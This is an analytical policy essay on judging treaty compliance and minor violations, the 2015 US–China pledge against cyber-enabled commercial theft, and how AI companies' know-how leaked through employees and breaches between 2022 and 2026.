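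Such a model would be the right tool for measuring harm, but it cannot measure intent. A list of acts of compliance can help with that. A government that lets foreign inspectors watch it destroy 1,846 missiles is acting as one would expect if it meant to keep the treaty, and an analyst who counts suspicious acts as evidence of bad faith should also count this as evidence of good faith.

Condition Seven, however, left out the Biological Weapons Convention, so even a perfect reply would have omitted the worst Soviet violation. It also left out nuclear testing, where the United States had recently withdrawn its charge. The senators' question about how much the violations mattered was fair, but they asked it only about agreements where the violations were likely to matter little.

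### How much to tolerate

In the same year Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, argued that governments should stop expecting strict compliance with treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) held that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, one that protects the interests the treaty is meant to serve. They thought most breaches were not calculated, but happened because treaty language can be ambiguous, some governments lack money or skilled officials, and big changes take time. Four years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, about half its parties had failed to report their data fully, and most of those that had not reported were developing countries that needed technical help.

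Chayes and Chayes compared marginal violations to speeding. Congress's technical advisers had used the same comparison to explain errors in measuring nuclear tests, but Chayes and Chayes meant drivers who really are over the limit. The average car on American highways travels perhaps ten miles an hour too fast, and the police mostly leave it alone. Enforcement aims to keep speeding within bounds rather than stop it.

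Krasnoyarsk was one of their main examples. They accepted that many saw the radar as a deliberate and egregious breach. But the ABM Treaty stayed in force, and the United States never seriously considered leaving over the radar, because it did not threaten the basic bargain. They thought Washington had been willing to tolerate violations "at the margin" in exchange for holding back a real Soviet attempt to shift the balance.

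In their account, a treaty may survive some cheating but collapse once too many parties cheat or a major power cheats too blatantly. They admitted that there is no objective way to find this point and that governments decide politically what is acceptable. This is a serious gap, because a government that tolerates each new marginal violation may learn how many a treaty can survive only after the treaty has failed.

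Their most useful case was oil pollution from tankers. For decades captains rinsed oily water into the sea, each discharge too small and too remote to police. From 1954 governments set and repeatedly tightened limits on how much oil a ship could release on a voyage, with modest results because nobody could measure discharges in mid-ocean. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. Governments stopped trying to add up thousands of small violations because inspectors could check the tanks once in port, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent.

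Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply, but thought Chayes and Chayes had drawn the wrong lesson. They imagined a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a neighbouring one, which has not. She finds few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose the treaties they sign, so a good record of compliance may show only that governments avoid promising anything hard.

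Downs and colleagues measured this by a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating while the others comply. Their example was a pair of countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. If one country cheats, the other suspends the agreement for *n* periods. Cheating does not pay as long as:

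gain from cheating for one period ≤ value of the treaty per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The figure 0.95 means that a country values each future period 5 percent less than the one before it. The sum in brackets is about 1.85 with two periods of punishment and 19 with permanent punishment, so no threat can sustain a treaty if a single period of cheating is worth more than 19 periods of cooperation. Downs and colleagues calculated that a treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment could support a tariff cut of at most about 37 percent.

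The calculation assumes that the other country notices the cheating. If it notices only one time in five, the punishment has to be about five times as large to have the same effect. Small, hidden violations bring little gain, so a mild penalty would deter them if detection were certain. Because it is uncertain, the penalty has to be larger, and a government that ignores violations below a significance threshold reduces the expected penalty for them to zero.

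The history of arms control partly supports their argument. The SALT agreements were shallow. SALT II let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had planned. Even the ABM Treaty required little at first, because both countries already doubted that missile defences were worth the cost, as Podvig and Woolf point out. Chayes and Chayes were relying on a treaty that neither side had been strongly tempted to break, at least until the United States began its Strategic Defense Initiative.

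The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 demanded much more, and its members cheated. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from acting on those they knew about or suspected. Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than Japan announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

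The INF Treaty and START are harder to explain this way, since they required deep cuts and contained no penalties. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that the cuts may not have been much of a sacrifice. This may be true, but it weakens their theory as a guide, because one could say the same of any deep treaty that holds. Their trade example supports the theory better. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the verdict, and members had authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also abolished the veto.

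Chayes and Chayes saw Krasnoyarsk as a success for persuasion. In their account, American officials patiently rebutted every Soviet excuse until Moscow had to comply or openly defy the treaty. It helped that prominent supporters of arms control, such as George Kennan and Robert McNamara, also called the radar a violation in print. But Katayev's note, which neither side of the debate took into account, shows that at least one official in the leadership's own apparatus had accepted the American case by 1986, and the Soviet government still held out for almost three more years. Gorbachev gave way when holding out threatened START, which he wanted. The two countries were close to agreement on it by then, and American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would be hard to win over while the radar stood.

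Washington enforced the treaty mildly, by withholding a future treaty while keeping the existing one in place. This suited a violation that was deliberate but had done little damage. Under the tariff model, the punishment would have been to suspend the agreement, and the United States would have lost the ABM Treaty over a radar that never worked.

### Later disputes

The United States did not always decide which violations to pursue by their military significance. START forbade either side to add warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared the result a new type, the RS-24. A new type had to look different so that inspectors could recognise it, but the RS-24 looked the same as the Topol-M. The two governments agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and fix a red box to the front of the missile's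 container. Podvig and Woolf write that adding the warheads would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States accepted the change, although it had spent six years contesting the Krasnoyarsk radar, which had no military value.

Russia had less success with another missile, the 9M729. In 2014 the United States accused it of breaking the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russian officials denied that the missile could fly that far and, according to Arms Control Wonk, treated the dispute as a "technical" matter. American intelligence had concluded that Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances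 from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, and together they amounted to a violation only if both used the same missile. The United States showed its evidence for this to some NATO allies but not to Russia or the public, and did not name the missile publicly until late 2017. Krepon suspected that the Russian military wanted back what Gorbachev had conceded, though he called this speculation. The two sides never agreed on the facts, as they had on the location of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which anyone could see. Neither government was still strongly committed to the treaty, and it ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew.

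Baker's criterion had only limited influence. An Arms Control Association article cited it when discussing how to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. But in the 2010 debate over New START, the Senate committee defined effective verification using Nitze's words and a similar formula from Gates, by then Secretary of Defense. Neither that definition nor Woolf's description of the American standard mentioned patterns.

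The old disagreement came up anyway. The Washington Times (2010) revealed a State Department report which said that Russian cheating would have little or no effect on the ability of the United States to strike back after an attack. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators he agreed. John McCain, one of the senators who had written to Reagan about Krasnoyarsk, asked him, "what's the point in having a treaty?" Chilton then said that cheating would matter, but that the United States would detect it if it was significant.

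McCain had identified a real problem. The safer a country is against cheating, the less it needs the other side's promise, and a treaty does not limit much if violating it never matters. The usual reply is that a treaty also makes a rival's forces more predictable, and that a large reserve of weapons deters cheating. New START, for example, let the United States keep spare warheads that it could load onto its missiles if Russia broke out of the treaty.

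In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) made an argument much like the one about the orchestras. DeSutter, who had run the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, opposed the treaty. She expected few Russian violations because the rules were so loose that Russia could do most of what it wanted without breaking them. She also thought that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink. A hundred hidden warheads would add 1 percent to a force of 10,000, but more than 6 percent to the 1,550 that New START allowed.

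The violations that did the most harm to New START concerned monitoring and involved no extra weapons. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024) reports that in February 2024 the State Department said Russia was not complying with the treaty's monitoring provisions, and that this had implications for its central limits. Refusing an inspection gives a country no immediate military advantage, but it makes every other violation harder to find, so a threshold based on military effect alone will rate it too low. *Assessing Strategic Risks after the Expiration of New START* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that the treaty's expiration on 5 February 2026 ended the last legally binding means for the United States and Russia to check each other's nuclear forces.

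## Trade secrets taken piece by piece and the 2015 US–China pledge

Copying a trade secret is harder to detect than moving missiles or plutonium, which nuclear inspectors can count or weigh. The original stays in place, and a thief can copy it a page at a time without the owner noticing. American officials have long suspected China of acquiring Western technology this way, and in September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a rule against one form of it. Their pledge is the closest precedent for a no-theft commitment, a state's promise not to steal another country's commercial AI technology or support its theft.

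### A thousand grains of sand

American counterintelligence officers used to explain Chinese espionage by imagining how three countries would spy on a beach. The Russians would send frogmen from a submarine to fetch buckets of sand at night, and the Americans would use satellites. The Chinese would send a thousand tourists to collect one grain each, have them shake out their towels at home, and end up knowing the most about the sand. Matthew Brazil (2020), in *A Better Debate is Needed about Beijing’s Espionage*, called the comparison "deeply flawed" and thought it encouraged a dangerous belief that Beijing employs tens of thousands of ordinary Chinese people abroad as spies.

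Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, did much to discredit the theory, according to Axios' *New book unveils China's formidable spy agencies* (2020). Mattis's *Beyond Spy vs. Spy* (2012) divided the theory into four claims: that Chinese intelligence focused on ethnic Chinese as sources, relied on amateurs, avoided the usual methods of spying and gathered large amounts of low-grade information.

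In most of the known cases, however, professional Chinese officers had recruited and paid sources who knew they were dealing with an intelligence service. One officer, possibly with a second, was responsible for four of the best-known recent cases. Some sources, such as the Frenchman Bernard Boursicot, were not Chinese. Many others were, but Mattis attributed this more to opportunity than to intent, because most of the officers worked from inside China and needed sources who could travel there.

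He also objected that the theory lumped together spies, companies and criminals out for profit. This is a strong objection to the idea that one organiser directs them all, but it does not show that small thefts are harmless. A thousand firms and employees who each steal for their own reasons could still help Chinese industry substantially. In that case, though, we could infer little about the government's intentions from the total.

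American rules on classified information contain a more careful version of the same idea. Under Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. For example, a fuel order, a list of cancelled leave and a harbour booking might each be harmless but together reveal when a warship will sail, whereas a thousand old fuel orders might reveal nothing.

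The first pieces of such a secret may be worthless until somebody has the last one and puts them all together, whereas every gram of stolen plutonium counts equally. The thousand tourists in the story all bring their sand to the same place, but competing companies would each keep their own pieces. Mattis noted that Chinese hackers might be sending home terabytes of data, but that nobody outside China knew what happened to it there.

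### What the two presidents promised

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's visit contains the pledge, and the law firm Akin Gump reproduces it in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge was a political commitment, not a treaty. Obama told reporters that the United States did not engage in such espionage, so by his account only China had to change its behaviour.

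Each condition leaves some kinds of taking outside the pledge.

| Condition | Examples of what falls outside it |
|---|---|
| A government conducts the theft or knowingly supports it | Hacking by criminals or patriotic volunteers without officials' knowledge |
| The theft is cyber-enabled | An employee carrying out paper documents; pressure on foreign companies to share technology in return for access to the Chinese market |
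| The target is intellectual property or confidential business information | The copying of millions of US government personnel records |
| The purpose is to give companies or commercial sectors an advantage | Stealing a fighter design for use by an air force |

The word "knowingly" gave Beijing a way to deny responsibility for any one hacker. That denial becomes less believable as the number of hackers grows, so a pattern of intrusions can be evidence that Beijing knew, even when no single intrusion is. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. If Washington used this channel to identify a hacking group, Beijing could hardly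 claim afterwards that it didn't know about the group.

The pledge covers only cyber-enabled theft, so it may apply to one theft and not to another that is otherwise identical. A theft is cyber-enabled if an intelligence officer persuades an engineer to install spying software on a company's network, but probably not if the engineer prints the same files and hands them over. A government could therefore keep the pledge and still steal secrets by using recruits instead of hackers. This gap matters for AI knowledge because much of it leaves with employees.

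Intent is the hardest condition to check. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) argued that the pledge concerned only the end user of the stolen information, so collecting it could not prove a breach. A foreign government may want the design of an aircraft engine to assess a rival's air force or to help its own manufacturers. The intrusion looks the same either way, and the same stolen copy can serve both purposes.

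Xi left this condition out of his public remarks. eWeek's *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* quotes him as promising that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties". Taken literally, that would also have banned stealing weapon designs, which neither government had renounced. The law professor Jack Goldsmith at first read the remarks as a sign that China had not fully accepted the American wording. Two days after the announcement, Goldsmith (2015), in *Correction/Update*, wrote that China had in fact accepted it.

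### Counting the intrusions

The first accusation came within a month, when the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of five American technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). Addady (2015) counted eleven attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline, the first on 26 September, the day after the announcement.

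CrowdStrike's software had blocked the attacks, so the hackers took no data. *How "Hat-tribution" on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking* (Carr, 2015) objected that the Chinese government might well be keeping its word. An attempt on the first day is weak evidence of a breach, since orders to stop take time to reach everybody. Attempts that continued for three weeks are harder to excuse, though it is unclear whether a failed theft counts as theft under the pledge.

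In June 2016 another security company, FireEye, published a longer record. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye had found 262 cases since early 2013 in which these groups broke into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) put the monthly count at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent fall in two years. It also reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping the pledge.

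FireEye labelled the compromises in its monthly graph "active", so a hacker who stayed in a network for six months would presumably count in all six. The fall therefore combines fewer new break-ins with shorter stays. Because victims often discover hackers late, the count for May 2016, which FireEye published in June, was probably too low. But late discovery cannot explain a decline that had lasted two years.

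The more important point is when the decline began. The number of compromises started to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It dropped further just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought the Chinese might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The company offered several explanations for the longer decline:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control. A FireEye manager told FCW that this might have caused an "administrative lull".
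- His campaign against corruption discouraged officials from using state hackers for their own ends.
- Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in public. The best-known of these exposures came in 2013 from Mandiant, a company that FireEye later bought, so FireEye was partly judging the influence of its own business.
- In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, and in 2015 Washington threatened sanctions.

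A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that one group of hackers had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russian government and diplomatic targets (*Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, 2016).

If China had stopped stealing, it was keeping its promise whatever its reason, but the reason affected how long the lull was likely to last. Hackers deterred by an indictment might stay away as long as the threat remained, but a lull caused by reorganisation would end when the reorganisation was complete.

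The intrusions also continued, with 13 of the groups entering corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye described ten cases or clusters of cases from about this period, none of which was a proven breach of the pledge. Three groups entered four companies connected with semiconductors, but FireEye saw no data theft. At other companies the hackers stole passwords or left themselves a way back in. In two cases they packaged files, apparently to remove them. One set concerned technology for American military projects and the other navigation software, which FireEye put in a "gray area" between military and economic use.

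A reader who judges each case separately will find no breach, but the ten together look more suspicious. Suppose each had a 30 percent chance of being commercial theft on government orders. If the doubts were independent, the chance that at least one was such a theft would be:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

But much of the doubt was common to all ten. If they all depended entirely on whether Beijing was still ordering hackers to steal for companies, the chance would be only 30 percent, however many cases FireEye described. The true chance probably lay between the two figures. FireEye believed that the groups ranged from soldiers and contractors to patriotic hackers and criminals, and questioned how consistently the state directed or supported them. This variety makes it more likely that some were working for the government, but it makes any one group's activity weaker evidence of a government policy.

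### From holding to broken

American judgements of whether China was keeping the pledge diverged in 2018. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets and other sensitive information. In an April commentary, the think tank CNAS (2018) still saw fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the pledge. It suggested that the word "knowingly" in the pledge might have encouraged China to make its operations easier to deny. According to Inside Cybersecurity, the State Department mentioned USTR's finding but said only that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence.

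In July James Lewis, a cyber specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said of the deal that "most people think it's holding" (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). He expected the sign of a break to come from the Chinese military. But in September CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said that Chinese hackers were breaching companies across the United States. The officer attributed most of the breaches to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, so anyone watching only the military could have missed them.

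USTR's *Update Concerning China’s Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (November 2018) collected the evidence of a revival in Chinese state hacking. CrowdStrike reported that the hacking was growing in pace and volume, and FireEye reported that dormant groups had become active again. CrowdStrike's technology chief dated the increase to about early 2017, well before the first American tariffs of the trade war, so the tariffs cannot have started it. The timing fits the theory of an administrative lull better but doesn't prove it.

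USTR gave no monthly count to compare with FireEye's. It cited a survey in which 68 percent of security professionals named China as the source of more observable attacks than any other country. The survey measured China's share of attacks, which could rise even if Chinese hacking fell, and it included spying that the pledge allowed. Chinese hackers had also begun to use generic tools that left few distinctive traces, so a count of identifiable Chinese intrusions could be too low for 2018, and perhaps for some of the quieter period before it.

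To show commercial intent, USTR relied partly on the match between the hackers' targets and China's industrial plans. A match with a broad sector is weak evidence, because the plans covered most kinds of advanced technology and a military spy would be interested in many of the same companies. A match with a specific product is stronger evidence. In October, prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers, six hackers working for them and two insiders at a French aerospace company. They alleged that the group had stolen data on an engine for commercial airliners while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop its own.

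That case met the conditions about government conduct, cyber means and commercial purpose unusually well, but prosecutors said the hacking ran from 2010 to May 2015, ending four months before the pledge. In another October case, they accused an intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, of posing as an official of a scientific association to obtain engine secrets from an American company's employee. This was state espionage with a likely commercial purpose, but Xu relied mainly on recruiting a person, which the pledge did not clearly cover. The two cases were good evidence that China had a long-running policy of acquiring aircraft technology, but they did little to show that it had broken the pledge.

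Senior officials were less cautious. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said on 1 November that China had promised not to "target American companies for economic gain" and that "obviously that commitment has not been kept". Sessions left out the condition about cyber means, which made the promise broader than the one Xi had made. A week later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). Joyce also said that the deal initially had "a marked impact" on Chinese behaviour.

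The charges that best fitted the accusation came on 20 December and concerned APT10, a hacking group that had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems. Prosecutors alleged that two of its members had worked with the Ministry of State Security and that the hacking had continued into 2018, so some of it came after the pledge.

### No agreed measure of a breach

Neither government ever announced a number or pattern of intrusions that would count as a breach. NDTV's *Obama Announces Understanding With China's Xi on Cyber Espionage* quotes Obama's test, which was whether words were "followed by actions". If they weren't, he could still impose sanctions. The twice-yearly meetings were meant to review responses to requests for help, and the two presidents did not agree on a baseline for the hacking.

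Observers therefore supplied their own standards. CrowdStrike pointed to the first attempts, FireEye looked for a trend, and CNAS looked for blatant violations. The same facts could support opposite conclusions. A 90 percent fall is a great success if the aim is to keep theft at a tolerable level, as Chayes and Chayes thought most treaties do. But Xi had promised no commercial theft at all, so if even a few of the remaining intrusions were for commercial theft, China was breaking the promise.

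A numerical limit would not have settled the matter easily. APT10 could break into one company that managed computer systems for others and, through it, reach many of its clients. An analyst could count this as one intrusion or as dozens, and a limit on intrusions would have rewarded hackers for choosing such targets. Counting victims or stolen files would have avoided that problem, but investigators often cannot tell what a hacker has copied.

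With no agreed measure, American officials could first call the pledge effective and later call it broken without identifying which intrusion broke it or in which month. China could also deny a breach without disputing any particular figure. In September 2018 it published a 71-page white paper that dismissed USTR's findings and accused the United States of "trade bullyism".

The United States could impose tariffs without showing that China had broken the 2015 pledge. The trade law that USTR used required it to find only that Chinese practices were unreasonable or discriminatory and burdened American commerce. USTR judged the hacking together with three practices the pledge did not cover: pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, unfair licensing rules, and state-directed purchases of American firms. The United States could therefore respond to the combined effect of many acts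 without proving who had ordered each one, and China could not expect to avoid the tariffs just by keeping the pledge. The tariffs took effect on about $50 billion of Chinese goods in July and August 2018 and on another $200 billion in September, before Sessions and Joyce declared the pledge broken.

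## AI knowledge that leaves with people and documents, 2022–2026

The 2015 pledge covered only cyber theft that a government carried out or knowingly supported. Much of what AI companies know leaves in other ways. An engineer at Google copied files for his own start-up. Eight employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left for OpenAI, a competitor, at around the same time. Hackers have also broken into OpenAI and into Mercor, a supplier of training data. These companies lost, or say they lost, knowledge about how to build AI models rather than the finished models.

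### What there is to take besides the weights

Model weights are an AI company's most valuable possession, because whoever has them can run the finished model without paying for the research or training. But Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data without anyone noticing. Toner heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

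A thief can also take the ingredients, which Toner divides into hardware, training data and algorithmic secrets. Algorithmic secrets include a model's architecture (the design of the network), its training recipe (the steps that turn random numbers into a working model), practical know-how and unpublished research ideas.

A secret short enough to state in one sentence can still be valuable, because discovering it may have taken far more work than repeating it. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models to learn how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. They found that both should increase in equal proportion, and that most developers had been building models too large for the text they used. A model DeepMind trained by this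 rule outperformed an older one four times its size that had used the same computing power. DeepMind published the rule, but if it had kept it secret, a single departing employee could have revealed the result of more than 400 experiments in one sentence.

Knowing what failed is useful too. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, only one of which works, and tests them one at a time in random order. It will need 10.5 tests on average to find the one that works. If a new colleague names the right idea, the team needs only one test to confirm it. If the colleague remembers only five ideas that failed, the team still needs 8 tests on average. Knowing about one failure saves far fewer tests than knowing the right idea, but somebody who has spent years at a laboratory remembers many failures. The use of this knowledge is also hard to trace, because skipping an experiment leaves no evidence, whereas an investigator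 may find a stolen method in a competitor's code.

Some know-how is never written down. Training a large model can take months, and when the people in charge see an odd reading, they have to decide whether to stop or wait for the problem to pass. They learn to do this mostly from past mistakes, and may not be able to state a rule. A rival can get this judgment only by hiring someone who has it or by making the same mistakes. Stolen documents are therefore probably worth more to a company that has also hired someone who knows how to use them.

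### The files from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. For about a year from the spring of 2022, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. By the government's count, he transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, or roughly 100 documents a month.

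Other counts are lower. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first alleged the theft of more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* mentions more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. That figure probably covers only pages relevant to the charges, since much of what a company marks confidential has no value to a competitor.

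The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. While collecting them, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. According to the Justice Department, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

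It is unclear how much Zhisuan could have gained. Toner pointed out that stolen chip designs are of limited use to anyone without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to one Taiwanese company. The software for coordinating chips can be used without those factories. But the judge, Vince Chhabria, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

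In January 2026 a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Economic espionage was therefore easier to prove than a breach of the 2015 pledge, which would have required Beijing's involvement.

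Prosecutors still failed to prove it. They showed that Ding had praised China's AI policies to investors, applied for a government talent programme in Shanghai, and planned to work with two state-controlled organisations. But their evidence of those plans dated from September and October 2023, months after he finished uploading the files in April. Chhabria said he could hardly infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in the autumn. A prosecutor replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022, but that possibility is not proof beyond reasonable doubt.

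The December download did come after those contacts. Prosecutors argued after the trial that it was part of the same crime, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. In August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. The acquittal means that the prosecutors' evidence of Ding's plans came from too late a date to establish his earlier motive. It leaves no real doubt about the theft, and it doesn't show that Ding had no wish to help Beijing.

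On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. Restitution compensates the victim for a loss, so the sum does not measure what the technology could have been worth to a competitor.

The US government responded again in October, when the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of these entities' shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions has its own significance threshold, since it covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from "significant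 theft" of American trade secrets, but it allowed the government to act without first proving that Ding had meant to help the Chinese state.

### Two break-ins

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, according to *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, a July 2024 *New York Times* article by Cade Metz. Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, described the stolen details as algorithmic secrets.

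OpenAI's executives told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Keeping quiet was defensible for a single incident, and publicity might have encouraged other hackers. But outsiders didn't learn of the intrusion for more than a year. If every company stays silent about intrusions it considers minor, nobody can find out whether the same hacker has broken into several of them.

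Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), the company confirmed a breach in spring 2026 that may have exposed company and user data. The attackers got in by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used piece of free software.

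Toner told senators that the hackers had stolen four terabytes of data, much of it probably usable for training advanced models. A customer's instructions to the experts could be just as revealing, since they show what a company wants its next model to learn and how it judges answers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) warned that the breach might have exposed such training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

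The similarity between four terabytes and Toner's estimate for the size of a leading model's weights means little, because Mercor also held material on the people it recruited. Lawsuits described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* mention background checks and recorded interviews, though Mercor disputes the suits' claims. Recordings take up a lot of space, and a few pages of instructions could be worth more to a competitor than most of the other data.

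The number of victims is also misleading. If the attackers got material from three AI companies, it was still one break-in with one cause, much like the intrusions that APT10 carried out through companies managing other firms' computers, and would be weak evidence that anyone was pursuing the three companies separately. The number still matters for judging harm, because one buyer of the data could learn from all three companies at once.

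### What an employee may take along

Under US law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. An employee who memorises a secret formula has no more right to use it in a new job than one who photographs it. But general skill and experience belong to the employee, even if an employer paid for the years it took to acquire them.

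The distinction is easy at the extremes. A researcher can use what she has learned about spotting a faulty training run, but she can't hand over her old employer's exact settings. It is harder when she remembers that the old employer spent six months on a method and gave up. If she advises her new colleagues against that method, she could be using a secret that was expensive to learn or simply showing good judgment, and she may not be sure which.

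Law and policy favour letting researchers move to competitors. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids judges from blocking a person's employment, and lets them attach conditions only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. This makes recruitment the most ambiguous way for knowledge to leave. The hiring company has an obvious lawful reason to recruit, and there is no log of what the researcher remembers.

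xAI discovered how difficult this makes a lawsuit. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI pointed to eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI. Nor had xAI alleged facts showing that they used any stolen secrets in their new jobs, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports.

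xAI revised its complaint and lost again in June, this time without permission to try a third version. Its revised case included the claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal. Lin found that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has sued Li separately.

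The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler thought the February ruling rested on a basic principle, that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". According to *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, an account by her firm, Beck Reed Riden, she added that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough by themselves. A plaintiff has to show that the new employer received and used the secrets.

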